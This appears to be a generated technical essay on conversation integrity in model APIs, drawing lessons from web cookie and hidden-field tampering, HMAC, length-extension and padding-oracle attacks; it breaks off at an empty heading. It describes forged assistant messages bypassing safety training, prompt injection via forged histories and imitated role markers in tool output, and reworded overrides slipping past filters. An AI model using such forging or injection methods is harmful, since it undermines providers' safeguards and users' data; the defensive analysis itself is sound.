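# Conversation integrity in model APIs: lessons from client-held state on the web

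## Who holds the state, and what protecting it means

Conversation integrity means that the history a language model reads is the one that took place, unaltered and in order. Most AI companies offer their models to other people's software through an API (application programming interface, the address and format through which one program uses another), and the server keeps nothing from one request to the next. To continue a conversation, a program has to resend the earlier questions and answers along with the new question. Whoever controls that program can therefore carry out history forging, which means changing the model's earlier replies or adding messages that nobody ever exchanged.

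Web developers had the same arrangement a generation earlier. From about 2000 they learned that a shop that writes a price into a page and reads it back from the customer's browser may get a different price. They tried cryptographic tags, records on the server and signed tokens, and people documented in detail how each failed. Much of that experience applies to models, but some does not, mostly because the rules about who may write what are different.

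### Stateless servers

Browsers and most APIs communicate over HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, defines HTTP as stateless, which means a server can understand each request in isolation. Large sites depend on this because they run many machines behind one address, and a visitor's first request may go to one machine and the second to another. Relays between browser and server can also reuse one connection for several people, so the standard forbids a server to assume that two requests on a connection come from the same client, unless the connection is secured and specific to that client. The client is the program that sends the requests, and a developer, a website visitor or an automated agent may be running it. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, also warns application designers that a server may process two requests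 in a different order from the one in which the client sent them. Any application that depends on the order of requests therefore has to include that order in its own data.

Fielding had given the reasons for the design in 2000, in *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, a dissertation chapter on the architecture of the web. If each request contains everything needed to understand it, a monitoring tool can interpret it without looking at any others. Recovery from partial failures is also easier, and the server can free its memory as soon as it has answered. Fielding also named two drawbacks. The client sends the same data repeatedly, and the server loses some control because the application depends on every version of the client behaving correctly. Fielding's concern there was faulty or outdated code, but a dishonest client can exploit the same dependence.

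A shop still has to know whose basket it is looking at, so the client or the server must keep the state, meaning whatever the application needs to know from earlier requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), a draft of the next cookie standard, gives an example of each. A cookie is a short text that a server sends to a browser and that the browser returns with later requests. The server in the example sets two cookies, `lang=en-US` and `SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The first contains the state itself, so the server can read the visitor's language preference from it without keeping a record. This is client-held state, which is data that a server gives to a client and relies on when the client sends it back. The second is a session identifier, a value that means nothing until the server uses it to look up a stored record.

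Nothing in the browser prevents a visitor from editing either cookie. Editing the first gets them the site in another language. Editing the second gets them nothing unless the new value happens to belong to somebody else, which is why such identifiers have to be long and random. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the standard that the draft would replace, warns that a malicious client could alter a cookie before sending it.

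### What a model receives

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the client sends the full history with each request. (A beta option lets the server keep the history.) The guide's example of a longer conversation has three messages, each with a role that labels its supposed author. The first has the role "user" and reads "Hello, Claude". The second has the role "assistant", which marks the model's own replies, and reads "Hello!". The third is another "user" message, asking for a description of large language models. The model answers it in light of the other two. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words and word fragments. The opening greeting alone takes 12 input tokens, and the three-message request takes 30. A long conversation repeats far more text, so the first drawback Fielding gives for statelessness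 applies here too.

Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, and that the "Hello!" in that example was written this way. The server accepts the request and the model replies as usual.

Messages can also have the role "system" or "tool". A system message holds instructions about how the model should behave, normally from the developer, and a tool message holds the output of a program that the model has called. On Anthropic's newer models, a system message can also appear partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the instructions at the top. The list that the client sends can therefore contain messages with very different levels of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each instruction has an authority level that determines which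 one the model should follow when two conflict. If a message is labeled with the wrong role, the model may give it more authority than its author had.

All chat models work by continuing a single sequence of tokens, so the list of messages must first be converted into one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used library of open models, explains how. Each model comes with a chat template, a formatting recipe that joins the messages and usually inserts control tokens, special markers that show where a message begins or ends, or whose it is. These markers differ even between closely related models. One model has markers for the start and end of each user message, while another built on the same base has a marker for each speaker. Many templates finish with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it a model may continue the user's message instead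 of answering. OpenAI publishes a library called Harmony that converts system, developer and user messages into tokens for its gpt-oss models.

The template puts the assistant's marker in front of a message because the request labelled the message that way. No token records whether the model produced the text, so the model can check the label only against the wording. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) describes conversation history as infrastructure rather than a property of the model. Software stores the history and feeds it back to the model at every turn, and anyone who can write to the store can rewrite what the model appears to have said.

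### Four kinds of protection

"Secure" can mean at least four things when another party handles the data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since its author finished it. Authenticity means that the data comes from the party it names as its author. Confidentiality means that only the intended readers can read it. Freshness means that the data is current and still valid, not a replay of data that has already taken effect.

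A paper prescription illustrates the difference between integrity, authenticity, freshness and confidentiality. A doctor writes it, a patient carries it and a pharmacist reads it. If the patient changes 10 tablets to 100, the prescription loses its integrity, even though the sheet and the signature are still the doctor's. If a forger prints his own prescription and hands it over unaltered, it has integrity but not authenticity. It may also be fresh, if he wrote it that morning and no pharmacy has filled it. A sealed envelope would keep either prescription confidential, but it wouldn't make the prescription genuine. A prescription that is genuine, unaltered and sealed still lacks freshness if it is from last year.

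Integrity and authenticity are harder to separate in cryptography than in the pharmacy example. An altered message is no longer the one its author wrote, so the usual tools protect both properties at once. The standard example is a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key.

Freshness is easier to overlook. Barth recommends that servers sign and encrypt their cookies, but points out that this does not prevent an attacker from moving a cookie to another browser or sending it again later. Sending it again is called replay, and it can make a server act twice on the same cookie even though every byte is genuine.

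Barth also mentions splicing, in which an attacker combines cookie contents from two separate visits into a state that never existed. Conversations are especially vulnerable to splicing because their meaning depends on the order of the messages. If a provider tagged each message separately, a client could drop a refusal, swap two replies or bring in an answer from another conversation, and every message would still pass the check. This is why the definition of conversation integrity includes the words "in order", and why a tag that secures it has to cover each message's position and the conversation it belongs to.

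None of the four properties concerns whether the history is true. Giovanny and colleagues state this as a lemma about systems that compare a stored history with a fingerprint taken earlier. A match shows that the history is the one the system stored, so even a perfect integrity check will accept a false statement by the model if it hasn't been changed since.

### Three situations

Who needs protection from whom depends on the system. Three cases cover most of the ground.

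| | A developer calls a model API | A visitor uses a website's chatbot | A third party's text reaches an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could alter the history | The developer, by right; an intruder in the developer's storage | The visitor, if the browser holds the history | The third party, by adding text that the agent will read |
| Who is harmed | Often nobody; the developer after an intrusion; the provider and the public if forging defeats a safety rule | The site's operator | The agent's user |
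| Who could check | The provider, for its model's replies; the developer, for stored copies | The site's server | The agent's operator, for the origin of each text |

A developer using a model API is allowed to write the conversation history, including the model's side of it, for instance to show the model the kind of answer they want. A provider that refused every history containing replies its model had not produced would break ordinary programs that its own documentation allows. In an online shop, by contrast, only the shop sets prices, so the server should refuse an order if the price that comes back differs from the one it sent. A cryptographic tag can show that a message differs from the model's original reply, but deciding whether the difference matters requires a rule about permissions.

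Some developers do abuse the freedom. Giovanny and colleagues cite work by Duan and Qian (2025) in which forged assistant messages got around models' safety training. Such forgeries put the provider and anyone harmed by the output at risk. Only the provider could detect them, and only if it had kept or tagged its model's replies. An intruder who rewrites conversations in a developer's database is a simpler problem, because the developer wants the history intact and can check the stored copy independently.

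A website's chatbot typically adds a server between the visitor's browser and the model provider, belonging to the site or to the company that sold it the chatbot. If the browser holds the history, the visitor can edit it, and the server forwards the edited version under the operator's own account. To the provider, this looks like a paying developer using a developer's rights. Only the site's server is well placed to notice the edit, since every genuine reply passed through it. Like the shopper, the visitor is acting without permission, because nobody allowed them to write the assistant's messages, let alone the system's. The operator pays for the resulting replies and is responsible for them.

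This weakness is common in live products. Giovanny and colleagues report that Kaya and colleagues (2026) examined 17 chatbot plugins, which together serve more than ten thousand websites, and found that eight of the plugins sent conversation histories without integrity protection. Forging the history made prompt injection three to eight times as successful. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, although the person who wrote the text has no authority to give one.

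The third case also involves prompt injection, but here the attacker has no access to the history. An agent is a program in which a model calls tools, reads the results and acts on them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists as a risk an assistant that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. The agent fetches the page, and its own software adds the text to the history as a tool result. The history accurately records what the agent read, so conversation integrity holds and every check on it would pass, but the user may still lose money or data if the agent follows the instructions.

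The operator can check provenance, because the agent's software can identify which text came from outside and label it, but outsiders can attack the labels. Giovanny and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2026) in which tool output contained imitations of role markers, so that part of a web page or file looked to the model like a message from someone else. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, this raised the success rate of attacks from 5.18 to 32.05 percent. The attack in effect forges history from inside a single genuine message, and software can counter it by stripping anything that resembles a marker before the text reaches the model.

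An instruction in ordinary prose has no such distinguishing feature. In what they call an informal argument, Giovanny and colleagues say that no filter outside the model can catch all instructions that override the rightful ones without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their tests are consistent with this. When overriding instructions had a recognizable form, the filters reduced the rate at which models adopted the false claim to 0.0 percent. When the instructions were reworded without that form, models adopted the claim 47.7 to 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as with no filter.

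## Web applications that trusted hidden fields and cookies

Online shops of the late 1990s kept much of their state in the pages they sent out. A page with an "add to basket" button contains a form, which is a set of named values that the browser sends to the server when the customer presses the button. The customer fills in some values, such as the quantity, and the shop supplies others as hidden fields, which the browser sends but doesn't display. If the form contains the item's name, weight, product number and price, the shop's software can add the item to the basket without looking anything up.

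Login systems used cookies in much the same way. After checking a visitor's password, a site had to recognize that visitor on every later request. Many sites put a user name, an account number or a marker such as `authenticated=true` in a cookie and read it back each time.

Developers thought this was safe because neither hidden fields nor cookies look like input. The developer writes the value, the visitor normally never sees it, and in ordinary testing it comes back unchanged. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of recurring flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, attributes the error to this assumption in its entry *CWE-472*. Even developers who checked their input could make the mistake. Another entry, *CWE-565*, describes programs that properly validate the values in a web address but skip the cookies, because their developers wrongly assume attackers can't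 modify them. Attackers can do so in the browser or by sending the request from a different program.

MITRE's *Reliance on Cookies without Validation and Integrity Checking in a Security Decision* gives the example of a medical records site. When a user enters the correct password, the site sets a cookie to 1, which expires after two hours. The programmer had clearly thought about security, since the time limit ends forgotten logins. But the server never checks whether it issued the cookie, so it will show the records to anyone who sends one with that value.

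### Prices that the customer could change

On 1 February 2000, the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS) published an alert, *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications*. It named eleven products that let a customer change the price of an item. Most of the alert concerns prices in hidden fields, but customers could also lower the price by altering a hidden discount field or a price in a link's address. The software copied the altered price into its order database or the invoice e-mail, so the shop's records matched the customer's version. If the shop charged credit cards immediately, staff might not have a chance to compare the order with the catalogue before the payment went through.

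As a defence, several of the products checked where the form had come from. Browsers usually send the address of the previous page in a header called Referer (the misspelling is part of the standard), and the software looked for the shop's own address there. However, it also accepted requests with no Referer header. The client also writes that header, so the software was checking one value from the client against another.

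ISS had given the vendors 45 days before it published. In that time one vendor completed its repair, seven changed their products to make them more secure, and three supplied no information about a fix. ISS advised shops that couldn't upgrade to check the price of every item in every completed order. It also pointed to an article from September 1998, 17 months earlier, in which Lincoln Stein described how to detect tampering. In his method, the server computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the form's data and a secret key before sending the page, and computes it again when the form comes back. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the data.

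A shop doesn't need cryptography to protect a price, since it can read the product number from the form and look up the price in its own records. Stein's method matters more when the server has no other copy of the data, as when a model provider keeps no record of a conversation.

The number of shops with the flaw is uncertain. eWeek's *E-Commerce Insecurity* quotes an estimate of one-third of all shopping-cart applications at internet retailers, but the estimate came from the head of Sanctum, a company that sold security software. The article also reports that many sites didn't know they were vulnerable, in some cases because outside contractors had built them. Of the vendors named in the alert, seven had improved their products, including the maker of a program called Cart32. But in May 2000, Elias Levy (2000) noted on the security mailing list Bugtraq that a new report about Cart32 described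 the same flaw or a similar one, and concluded that the vendor "has not learned from their earlier mistake".

### Twenty-seven login systems

Tampering with a login cookie can be more serious than changing the price on one order, because it can open another person's account. In *Dos and Don'ts of Client Authentication on the Web*, Fu, Sit and colleagues at MIT (2001) examined the login systems of 27 sites. They weakened the protection on two, gained unauthorized access on eight, and recovered the secret key from one. The results show that large commercial sites were making elementary mistakes, but the proportions don't apply to the whole web because the survey, which they call informal, covered popular sites rather than a random sample.

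Each attack targeted the authenticator, the value a browser sends with every request after login to identify the user. Standard methods existed, but developers had reasons to avoid them. HTTP's basic scheme resends the user's password with each request, and few browsers supported its improved version. SSL, the encryption protocol that preceded TLS, could identify users through certificates, but ordinary people couldn't understand these, and a new SSL connection took about 90 milliseconds. Developers also wanted their own login pages. So they designed their own authenticators, often on teams where no one had a background in security.

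Fu and colleagues' main theoretical contribution is the interrogative adversary, an attacker who can send a site a reasonable number of requests, choosing each one based on earlier responses, but can't see anyone else's traffic. Any visitor to most sites has this much access. It is still powerful, because a site with open registration will issue authenticators for as many user names as the attacker invents, and its login check reveals whether a forged authenticator works. Cryptographers call this an adaptive chosen-message attack, and they expect a good authentication scheme to withstand it. The paper also defines an eavesdropping adversary, who can also read other people's traffic, and an active adversary, who can read and alter it.

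The damage depends on what the attacker can forge. In an existential forgery, the attacker produces a valid authenticator for some user but can't choose which. That is enough to read a subscription newspaper without paying. In a selective forgery, the attacker chooses the user, and so can read that person's e-mail or bank statements. In a total break, the attacker recovers the secret key and can then create authenticators for every user.

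WSJ.com, the site of the *Wall Street Journal*, suffered a total break. The site computed its authenticator by appending a secret string to the user name and running the result through `crypt()`, a Unix function for scrambling passwords. The designers seem to have expected this to work as a message authentication code (MAC), but `crypt()` uses only the first eight characters of its input. For a user name of eight characters or more, the secret had no effect on the output, and two such names that began with the same eight characters produced the same output.

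The truncation also let the team find the secret, "March20", one character at a time. With 128 possible characters in each of eight positions, guessing each position separately takes at most 128 × 8 = 1,024 attempts, or 17 minutes at one per second, while guessing the whole string at once could take 128⁸ attempts, or about two billion years.

Some other sites failed not through weak cryptography but because attackers could look up or guess the values that identified users. The cookies of highschoolalumni.com identified users by ID number and e-mail address, both available in a public database. FatBrain.com, a bookseller, numbered its sessions in sequence across all customers, so an attacker could guess another customer's number. The site used SSL, but encrypting a number in transit doesn't make it harder to guess. FatBrain had a separate, more secure login for purchases, but an attacker who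 guessed a session number could get the password for it by changing the registered e-mail address on the account pages and having the password sent there.

SprintPCS, a mobile phone company, had a reasonable login cookie but did not mark it for encrypted connections only, so browsers sent it unencrypted whenever a customer visited the main page. An eavesdropper could exploit this, though an interrogative adversary could not. Most of the sites had fixed their problems by the time the paper appeared.

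### An authenticator, field by field

Fu and colleagues also proposed a design of their own, which they describe as an example of good practice rather than a new invention. It is a cookie with three fields:

`exp=t&data=s&digest=MAC_k(exp=t&data=s)`

The `exp` field contains the expiry time *t*, in seconds since the start of 1970. Cookies already have an expiry date, but the browser enforces it, and the user controls the browser. WSJ.com set its cookie to expire after 11 hours, but the team kept theirs working indefinitely. Putting the time inside the authenticated text lets the server enforce the expiry.

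The `data` field contains *s*, which is any information about the user that the server needs but does not store, such as a user name. It can also be a session identifier. A newspaper that only needs to know that somebody has paid can leave it out. The field is not encrypted, so anyone who sees the cookie can read it.

The `digest` field is a MAC over the other two fields, computed with a key *k* that only the server has. The team recommended HMAC, a standard way of building a MAC from a hash function. The MAC also covers the field names and separators, so the text can be divided into fields in only one way. Without separators, "username" followed by "access" would give the same MAC as "user" followed by "nameaccess", and a MAC issued for one pair would be valid for the other.

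When the cookie comes back, the server rejects it if *t* has passed. Otherwise it recomputes the MAC and compares the result with `digest`. If the client changes the expiry time or the user name, the comparison fails, and the client can't compute a new MAC without the key. The server needs only the key, however many users it has, and any machine that holds the key can check any cookie. In the team's tests, the scheme added 1.2 milliseconds to a request, compared with 0.4 for HTTP's basic password scheme.

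The design provides integrity and authenticity but no confidentiality, and only limited freshness. Unless the site encrypts the connection, an eavesdropper can copy a cookie and replay it until it expires. To prevent replay altogether, the server would have to issue a new authenticator after each use and keep a record of recent ones. If a shop put a price in *s*, customers could also keep using that price until *t*, even if the shop had since raised it.

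Ending a single session early is also difficult. The server can ask the browser to delete the cookie, but a user who has saved a copy can keep using it. Replacing the key cancels every cookie and logs everybody out. Fu and colleagues therefore advise sites that need to end individual sessions to track them on the server, which gives up the main advantage of the design.

### The lesson as a catalogue entry

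MITRE's list now has several entries for these mistakes. The most general is CWE-642, "External Control of Critical State Data", which covers any product that stores security-critical state where unauthorized people can get at it. Such places include cookies, hidden fields, settings files and database records. The chatbot plugins that accept an unprotected conversation history from the browser also fit the definition. Two narrower entries are CWE-472, which covers hidden fields and other values that developers assume to be fixed, and CWE-565, which dates from 2006 and covers cookies. In 2009 MITRE added CWE-784, the entry with the medical records example, after a large number of reports about cookie-based logins.

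CWE-642 recommends repairs in the same order of preference as the shop example: keeping state on the server or, if a client must hold it, encrypting it and checking its integrity with a MAC. CWE-565 also recommends protection against replay.

Developers still make the error. GCVE's *Reliance on Cookies without Validation and Integrity Checking*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 106 flaws under CWE-565 in October 2026. GCVE's *External Control of Assumed-Immutable Web Parameter* listed 229 under CWE-472 in July. These figures count published reports, not affected sites, and the labels are applied loosely. Two of the 106 concern a web framework called Fiber, where the main problem was that another website could send requests in a user's name. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how common the flaw is, but individual records show that it persists. In 2024 GCVE recorded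 flaws that let people without an account change prices in two add-ons for WordPress, the website-building software. One flaw was in WPForms and affected purchases through the payment service Stripe, and the other was in Cost Calculator Builder PRO.

Applications that trust privileges stored in cookies have persisted as long as those that trust prices in forms. CIRCL's *Reliance on Cookies without Validation and Integrity Checking in a Security Decision* includes a July 2026 record for a Weintek industrial control panel that let ordinary users gain higher privileges by modifying cookies.

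A more serious case that year involved GlobalProtect, the remote-access service in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. The company's *CVE-2026-0257 PAN-OS* warns that attackers could bypass the login and open an unauthorized connection to a private network. The UAE Cyber Security Council attributes the flaw to login cookies that, in certain configurations, were poorly validated and poorly protected against tampering. The security company Rapid7 (2026) observed attackers exploiting the flaw.

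Some developers add a check and get it wrong, as WSJ.com did. VulnCheck's *CAT through 3.1.0 Session Cookie Forgery via Unkeyed hashCode Checksum* describes CAT, a server program that protected its session cookies with a checksum but no secret key, so anyone could compute a valid checksum for a forged cookie and become an administrator. CAT also tied each cookie to a network address, as Fu and colleagues had recommended, but an attacker could bypass this by setting a request header.

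## Message authentication codes on client-held state

A message authentication code (MAC) avoids CAT's mistake, because nobody can compute it without the secret key. The usual construction is HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997) set out for internet developers in *HMAC*. HMAC has held up well, but the software around it has failed when developers switched off the check, replaced it with something simpler, relied on encryption instead or lost control of the key.

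### The formula

HMAC applies a hash function twice:

`HMAC(K, text) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text ) )`

*H* is the hash function, such as SHA-256, and *K* is the secret key. Hash functions process their input in blocks, often of 64 bytes, so the server first extends the key with zeros to fill one block. The sign ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ stands for XOR, which flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The constant ipad is the byte 0x36 repeated to fill a block, and opad is the byte 0x5C repeated the same way. XORing the extended key with ipad gives the inner key, and XORing it with opad gives the outer key. The server hashes the inner key followed by the text, then hashes the outer key followed by that result. The output of the second hash is the tag.

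Krawczyk and colleagues include test values so programmers can check their code. With the hash function MD5, the key "Jefe" and the text "what do ya want for nothing?", the tag is `750c783e6ab0b503eaa86e310a5db738`. Changing one letter of the text produces an unrelated tag.

The key must be random and should be at least as long as the hash function's output. Krawczyk and colleagues also recommend replacing it periodically to limit the damage if someone obtains it. A server can shorten the tag to save space, but should keep at least half its length and no fewer than 80 bits. With a 128-bit hash, the best attack on HMAC that Krawczyk and colleagues knew of required about 2⁶⁴ tags made with the same key. Processing that much data at one gigabit per second would take 250,000 years.

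### One round trip

The login cookie in ASP.NET is a good example of a MAC in use. ASP.NET is a framework for building websites that Microsoft released in 2002, and by one estimate a quarter of all sites ran on it in 2010. Duong and Rizzo (2011), in *Cryptography in the Web*, describe how it creates and checks the cookie, which it calls an authentication ticket:

1. **Serialize.** After checking the password, the server writes the user name, the issue date, the expiry date and a few other fields as one string of bytes.
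2. **Tag.** It computes the HMAC of those bytes and appends it.
3. **Send.** It encrypts the bytes and the tag together and sends them to the browser as a cookie.
4. **Receive.** The browser returns the cookie with the next request, and the server decrypts it and separates the data from the tag.
5. **Recompute.** The server computes the HMAC of the data it has received.
6. **Compare.** If the new tag differs from the one in the cookie, the server rejects the cookie.
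7. **Use.** If the tags match and the ticket hasn't expired, the server treats the request as coming from the named user.

The encryption keeps the contents private and isn't necessary for the integrity check. For integrity, the server must compare the tags before it acts on anything in the cookie. ASP.NET didn't quite do this, because it decrypted the ticket first.

### ViewState and the objects inside it

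ASP.NET also protects a much larger piece of client-held state called ViewState. When a visitor submits a form, the server has to know what state the page's controls, such as text boxes, menus and tables, were in. ASP.NET writes that state into a hidden field, and the browser sends it back with the form. By default the server adds an HMAC, computed with a validation key, and rejects any request in which the HMAC is wrong. Developers can also choose to encrypt ViewState with a separate decryption key. Microsoft calls the two keys together a machine key.

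A forged ViewState can do more harm than a forged price because the server may rebuild objects from it. Programs keep data in objects, and each object belongs to a class, which includes code that may run when the program creates or changes the object. Serialization turns an object into bytes, and deserialization rebuilds it. Simple formats can describe only text and numbers, but richer ones also name each object's class, and the program creates an object of that class. An attacker who can write the bytes can therefore choose which code already on the server runs, and with what data. Some combinations of code and data let the attacker run their own program.

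PortSwigger's *ASP.NET ViewState without MAC enabled* warns that without the MAC, an attacker can make the server deserialize arbitrary data. With the MAC, the server deserializes only data tagged with its own key, so its safety depends on that key staying secret. A safer design uses a format that can't name classes and accepts only the fields the application expects. If the key leaks, an attacker can still forge a price or a user name, but can't take over the server.

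Unsafe deserialization remains a problem in old ASP.NET software. KBY Technologies' *Idunno.AntiCsrf CVE-2026-131914* (2026) covers a warning from the security company Mandiant about an add-on meant to stop other websites from sending requests in a user's name. The add-on's author stopped maintaining it in 2008. An attacker can run code on the server of a site that uses it by sending a single request, and attackers were already doing this in November 2026, when no patch existed.

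### A check that developers could switch off

Every version of ASP.NET checked the ViewState MAC by default, but developers could turn the check off with the `EnableViewStateMac` setting. A very large number of sites did so, partly on Microsoft's advice. Microsoft's *Farewell, EnableViewStateMac!* (2014) admits that the company's guidance many years earlier had said some applications could safely turn the check off and would run faster without it. Turning it off was never safe and didn't improve performance. Other developers turned it off so that a form on one page could submit its data to a different page, or to avoid giving several servers the same key.

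In December 2013 Microsoft warned that the setting could let an attacker run code on the server. Customers asked whether they were safe if they had the setting only on a page for administrators or on a site inside a company network, if they used SSL, or if they had turned off ViewState itself. Microsoft replied that none of these would prevent an attack. SSL, for example, protects data from people between the browser and the server, but here the attacker operates the browser.

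The warning came with an optional patch that made the check compulsory. ASP.NET 4.5.2, released in May 2014, removed the option to turn the check off, and in September Microsoft removed it from all earlier versions through its regular updates. Microsoft waited nine months after the warning because the change would affect so many sites. Sites that had turned off the check to avoid sharing a key between servers would probably stop working. A model provider that required tags on conversation histories would have a similar problem, since existing programs send histories without them.

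### Home-made signatures

Other developers did check a tag but, like WSJ.com, devised their own way of computing it. In September 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo announced that they could forge requests to the API of Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Independent programmers used the API to write applications that acted for Flickr's users. Flickr gave each application an eight-byte secret, and the application signed a request by putting the secret in front of the request's parameters and hashing the result with MD5.

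This looks like a MAC, since nobody can compute the hash from scratch without the secret. The weakness lies in the way MD5 and many other hash functions process text. They read one block at a time and keep a running result, and the final output is simply that result after the last block. Anyone who knows the output and the length of the input can therefore load the output back into the function and carry on with more text. If *m* is the original request, *p* is the filler that MD5 adds to complete the last block, and *x* is any addition, then

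`H(secret ‖ m)` is enough to compute `H(secret ‖ m ‖ p ‖ x)`

without knowing the secret. Cryptographers call this length extension. It doesn't require any flaw in the hash function as a hash function, and it works against SHA-256 as well as MD5.

HMAC prevents length extension by hashing twice. The client never sees the output of the inner hash, so an attacker can't extend the message from it. The output of the outer hash is visible, but the input to that hash is always one block of key followed by one inner result. If an attacker extends the outer hash, the new value isn't the correct tag for any text, so the server rejects it. MITRE's *CAPEC-461*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, cites the Flickr case and recommends HMAC as the fix.

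*MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr* (Rizzo, 2009) reports that an attacker could send requests in the name of any application that used the API. Combined with other weaknesses, this could give access to the accounts of people who had authorized such an application. The announcement also lists ten other services whose documentation described the same signing process, although the two researchers hadn't tested them. One of the ten, Remember The Milk, replied that it wasn't vulnerable. Voxel, a hosting company, concluded that it might be and changed its software immediately.

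The video site Vimeo tried to patch its own scheme by requiring a particular parameter to come first, but Rizzo found that an attacker could meet this requirement and still add data at the end. Vimeo then started on another fix. Adopting HMAC, which had been public for 12 years by then, would have removed the cause of the problem.

*Length-extension attacks are still a thing* (2025) reports that Bunny.net, a content delivery network, was still making this mistake. Bunny.net let customers protect links with a SHA-256 hash of a secret key followed by the link's parameters. Someone with one valid link could add parameters to the end and compute a matching hash. While the company worked on a fix, customers could add a dummy parameter whose name always sorted last, which kept an attacker from adding anything meaningful after it. The lasting fix is to use HMAC or a newer hash function that doesn't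 allow length extension, such as BLAKE3.

### Encryption mistaken for integrity

Encrypting a cookie may not stop someone without the key from making a useful change to it, because with many forms of encryption a modified cookie can still decrypt. Schneier on Security's *New Attack Against ASP.NET* (2010) describes the common assumption that a modified cookie will fail to decrypt.

ASP.NET used a method called cipher block chaining (CBC), which encrypts text in blocks and links each block to the one before it. The server recovers each block of text like this:

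`Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁`

Here *Cᵢ* is an encrypted block, *D* is decryption with the secret key, and *Pᵢ* is the resulting text. The client holds all the encrypted blocks. If it flips one bit in *Cᵢ₋₁*, the same bit flips in *Pᵢ*, because XOR passes the change through. The previous block of text, *Pᵢ₋₁*, turns into nonsense, but nothing in the method detects that.

An attacker can also learn the text if the server reveals enough about its decryption errors. CBC needs complete blocks, so the server pads the last one in a fixed pattern and checks the pattern when it decrypts. If a client can tell a padding error from other errors, each altered message it sends reveals a little about the decrypted text. A server that leaks this information is called a padding oracle. Serge Vaudenay described the attack in 2002. It takes on average 128 requests per byte, or 2,048 for a 16-byte block, and does not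 reveal the key. Duong and Rizzo also found a way to use the same leak to produce encrypted data that decrypts to a text of the attacker's choice.

ASP.NET gave the least protection to its least important data, the encrypted identifiers that pages used to refer to scripts and images. These identifiers had no MAC. By forging one, an attacker could make the server return other files from the site, including its configuration file, which by default contained the machine key in plain text. With that key, the attacker could create a login ticket for any user, including an administrator.

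The attack took 18,432 requests on average. Duong and Rizzo then found an ASP.NET component that sometimes returned decrypted text directly, which reduced the average to 1,894 requests and about three megabytes of data. The flaw had been in ASP.NET for almost three years. It affected microsoft.com and SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organizations.

ASP.NET put a MAC on its login tickets, but SANS's *ASP.NET Padding Oracle Vulnerability* explains why this didn't stop padding oracle attacks. The MAC was inside the encrypted ticket, so the server had to decrypt the ticket before checking the MAC, and by then it had already revealed whether the padding was correct. In Duong and Rizzo's tests, ASP.NET 4.0 either put a MAC on ViewState or encrypted it, but never both, so a developer who turned on encryption for extra protection lost the integrity check.

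Microsoft's first workaround dealt only with padding errors, and the faster attack was still possible. The full repair, released on 28 September 2010, worked by "additionally signing all data that is encrypted by ASP.NET" (Microsoft, *Out Of Band Security Update for ASP.NET*, 2010). Duong and Rizzo concluded that programming libraries should offer authenticated encryption whenever a developer asks for encryption. Authenticated encryption combines secrecy with an integrity check, so the developer doesn't have to choose a method for each or decide which to apply first.

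### One key for many purposes

An attack on image identifiers led to forged logins partly because ASP.NET used one machine key for everything. *Cryptographic Improvements in ASP.NET 4.5, pt. 1* (Broderick, 2012), written by a developer on the ASP.NET team, describes another consequence. The component that served scripts returned the decrypted text whenever its first byte had a certain value. Login tickets began with random bytes, so one in 256 had that value, and a user who logged in often enough would get a ticket that the component would decrypt on request. Microsoft's own security team found this problem and fixed it in 2011.

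ASP.NET 4 also let developers protect their own data with the machine key. Some applications took data from a client, had ASP.NET encrypt and tag it, and returned the result. A client could submit data in the format of a login ticket for the user "admin" and receive a valid ticket. The key was secret and the MAC was correct, but the client had written the data that the server tagged.

Broderick calls it unrealistic to expect developers to know every internal format well enough to avoid such collisions. A better design uses a different key for each purpose or includes the purpose in the tagged data, which is one form of the binding signed tokens rely on. A model provider could repeat the error in the second example by tagging an entire conversation, including assistant messages the client wrote, and later accepting the tag as evidence that its model produced those messages.

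### Keys that anyone could look up

ASP.NET can generate a machine key automatically, but each machine then has a different one. This works for a site with a single server. On a site with several, one server may send a page and another may receive the completed form. The second server then computes a different tag and rejects a genuine ViewState. The developer of such a site therefore has to create one key and copy it into the configuration of every server.

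ASP.NET offered no easy way to do that. Duong and Rizzo found that websites that generated keys were popular with its developers, and that people rarely changed the default keys in applications they had downloaded. In its 2014 announcement, Microsoft referred developers to a support article with a script for generating a key, and warned them never to use an online generator. But a key copied from a manual passes every test a developer is likely to run. It also tends to stay in place, because ASP.NET accepts only one machine key at a time, so changing it invalidates every cookie and open page.

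In February 2025 Microsoft reported finding more than 3,000 machine keys in public places such as code repositories and documentation. Its investigation began after an unidentified attacker used one of these keys to forge a ViewState in December 2024. The server accepted it and loaded Godzilla, a tool for controlling a compromised machine. Microsoft saw only limited activity of this kind, but it considered public keys potentially more dangerous than stolen ones, which criminals often have to buy, because a public key may appear in several repositories and developers may have copied it unchanged.

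Microsoft removed sample keys from some of its documentation and published hashes of the keys it had found, so that administrators could check for their own key without the list revealing any keys. It told sites with one server to return to automatic keys, and server farms to generate a new key and install it on every machine. If an attacker has already used the old key, replacing it doesn't remove whatever they installed, so Microsoft recommended a full investigation in that case and possibly reinstalling the server.

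### Stolen keys

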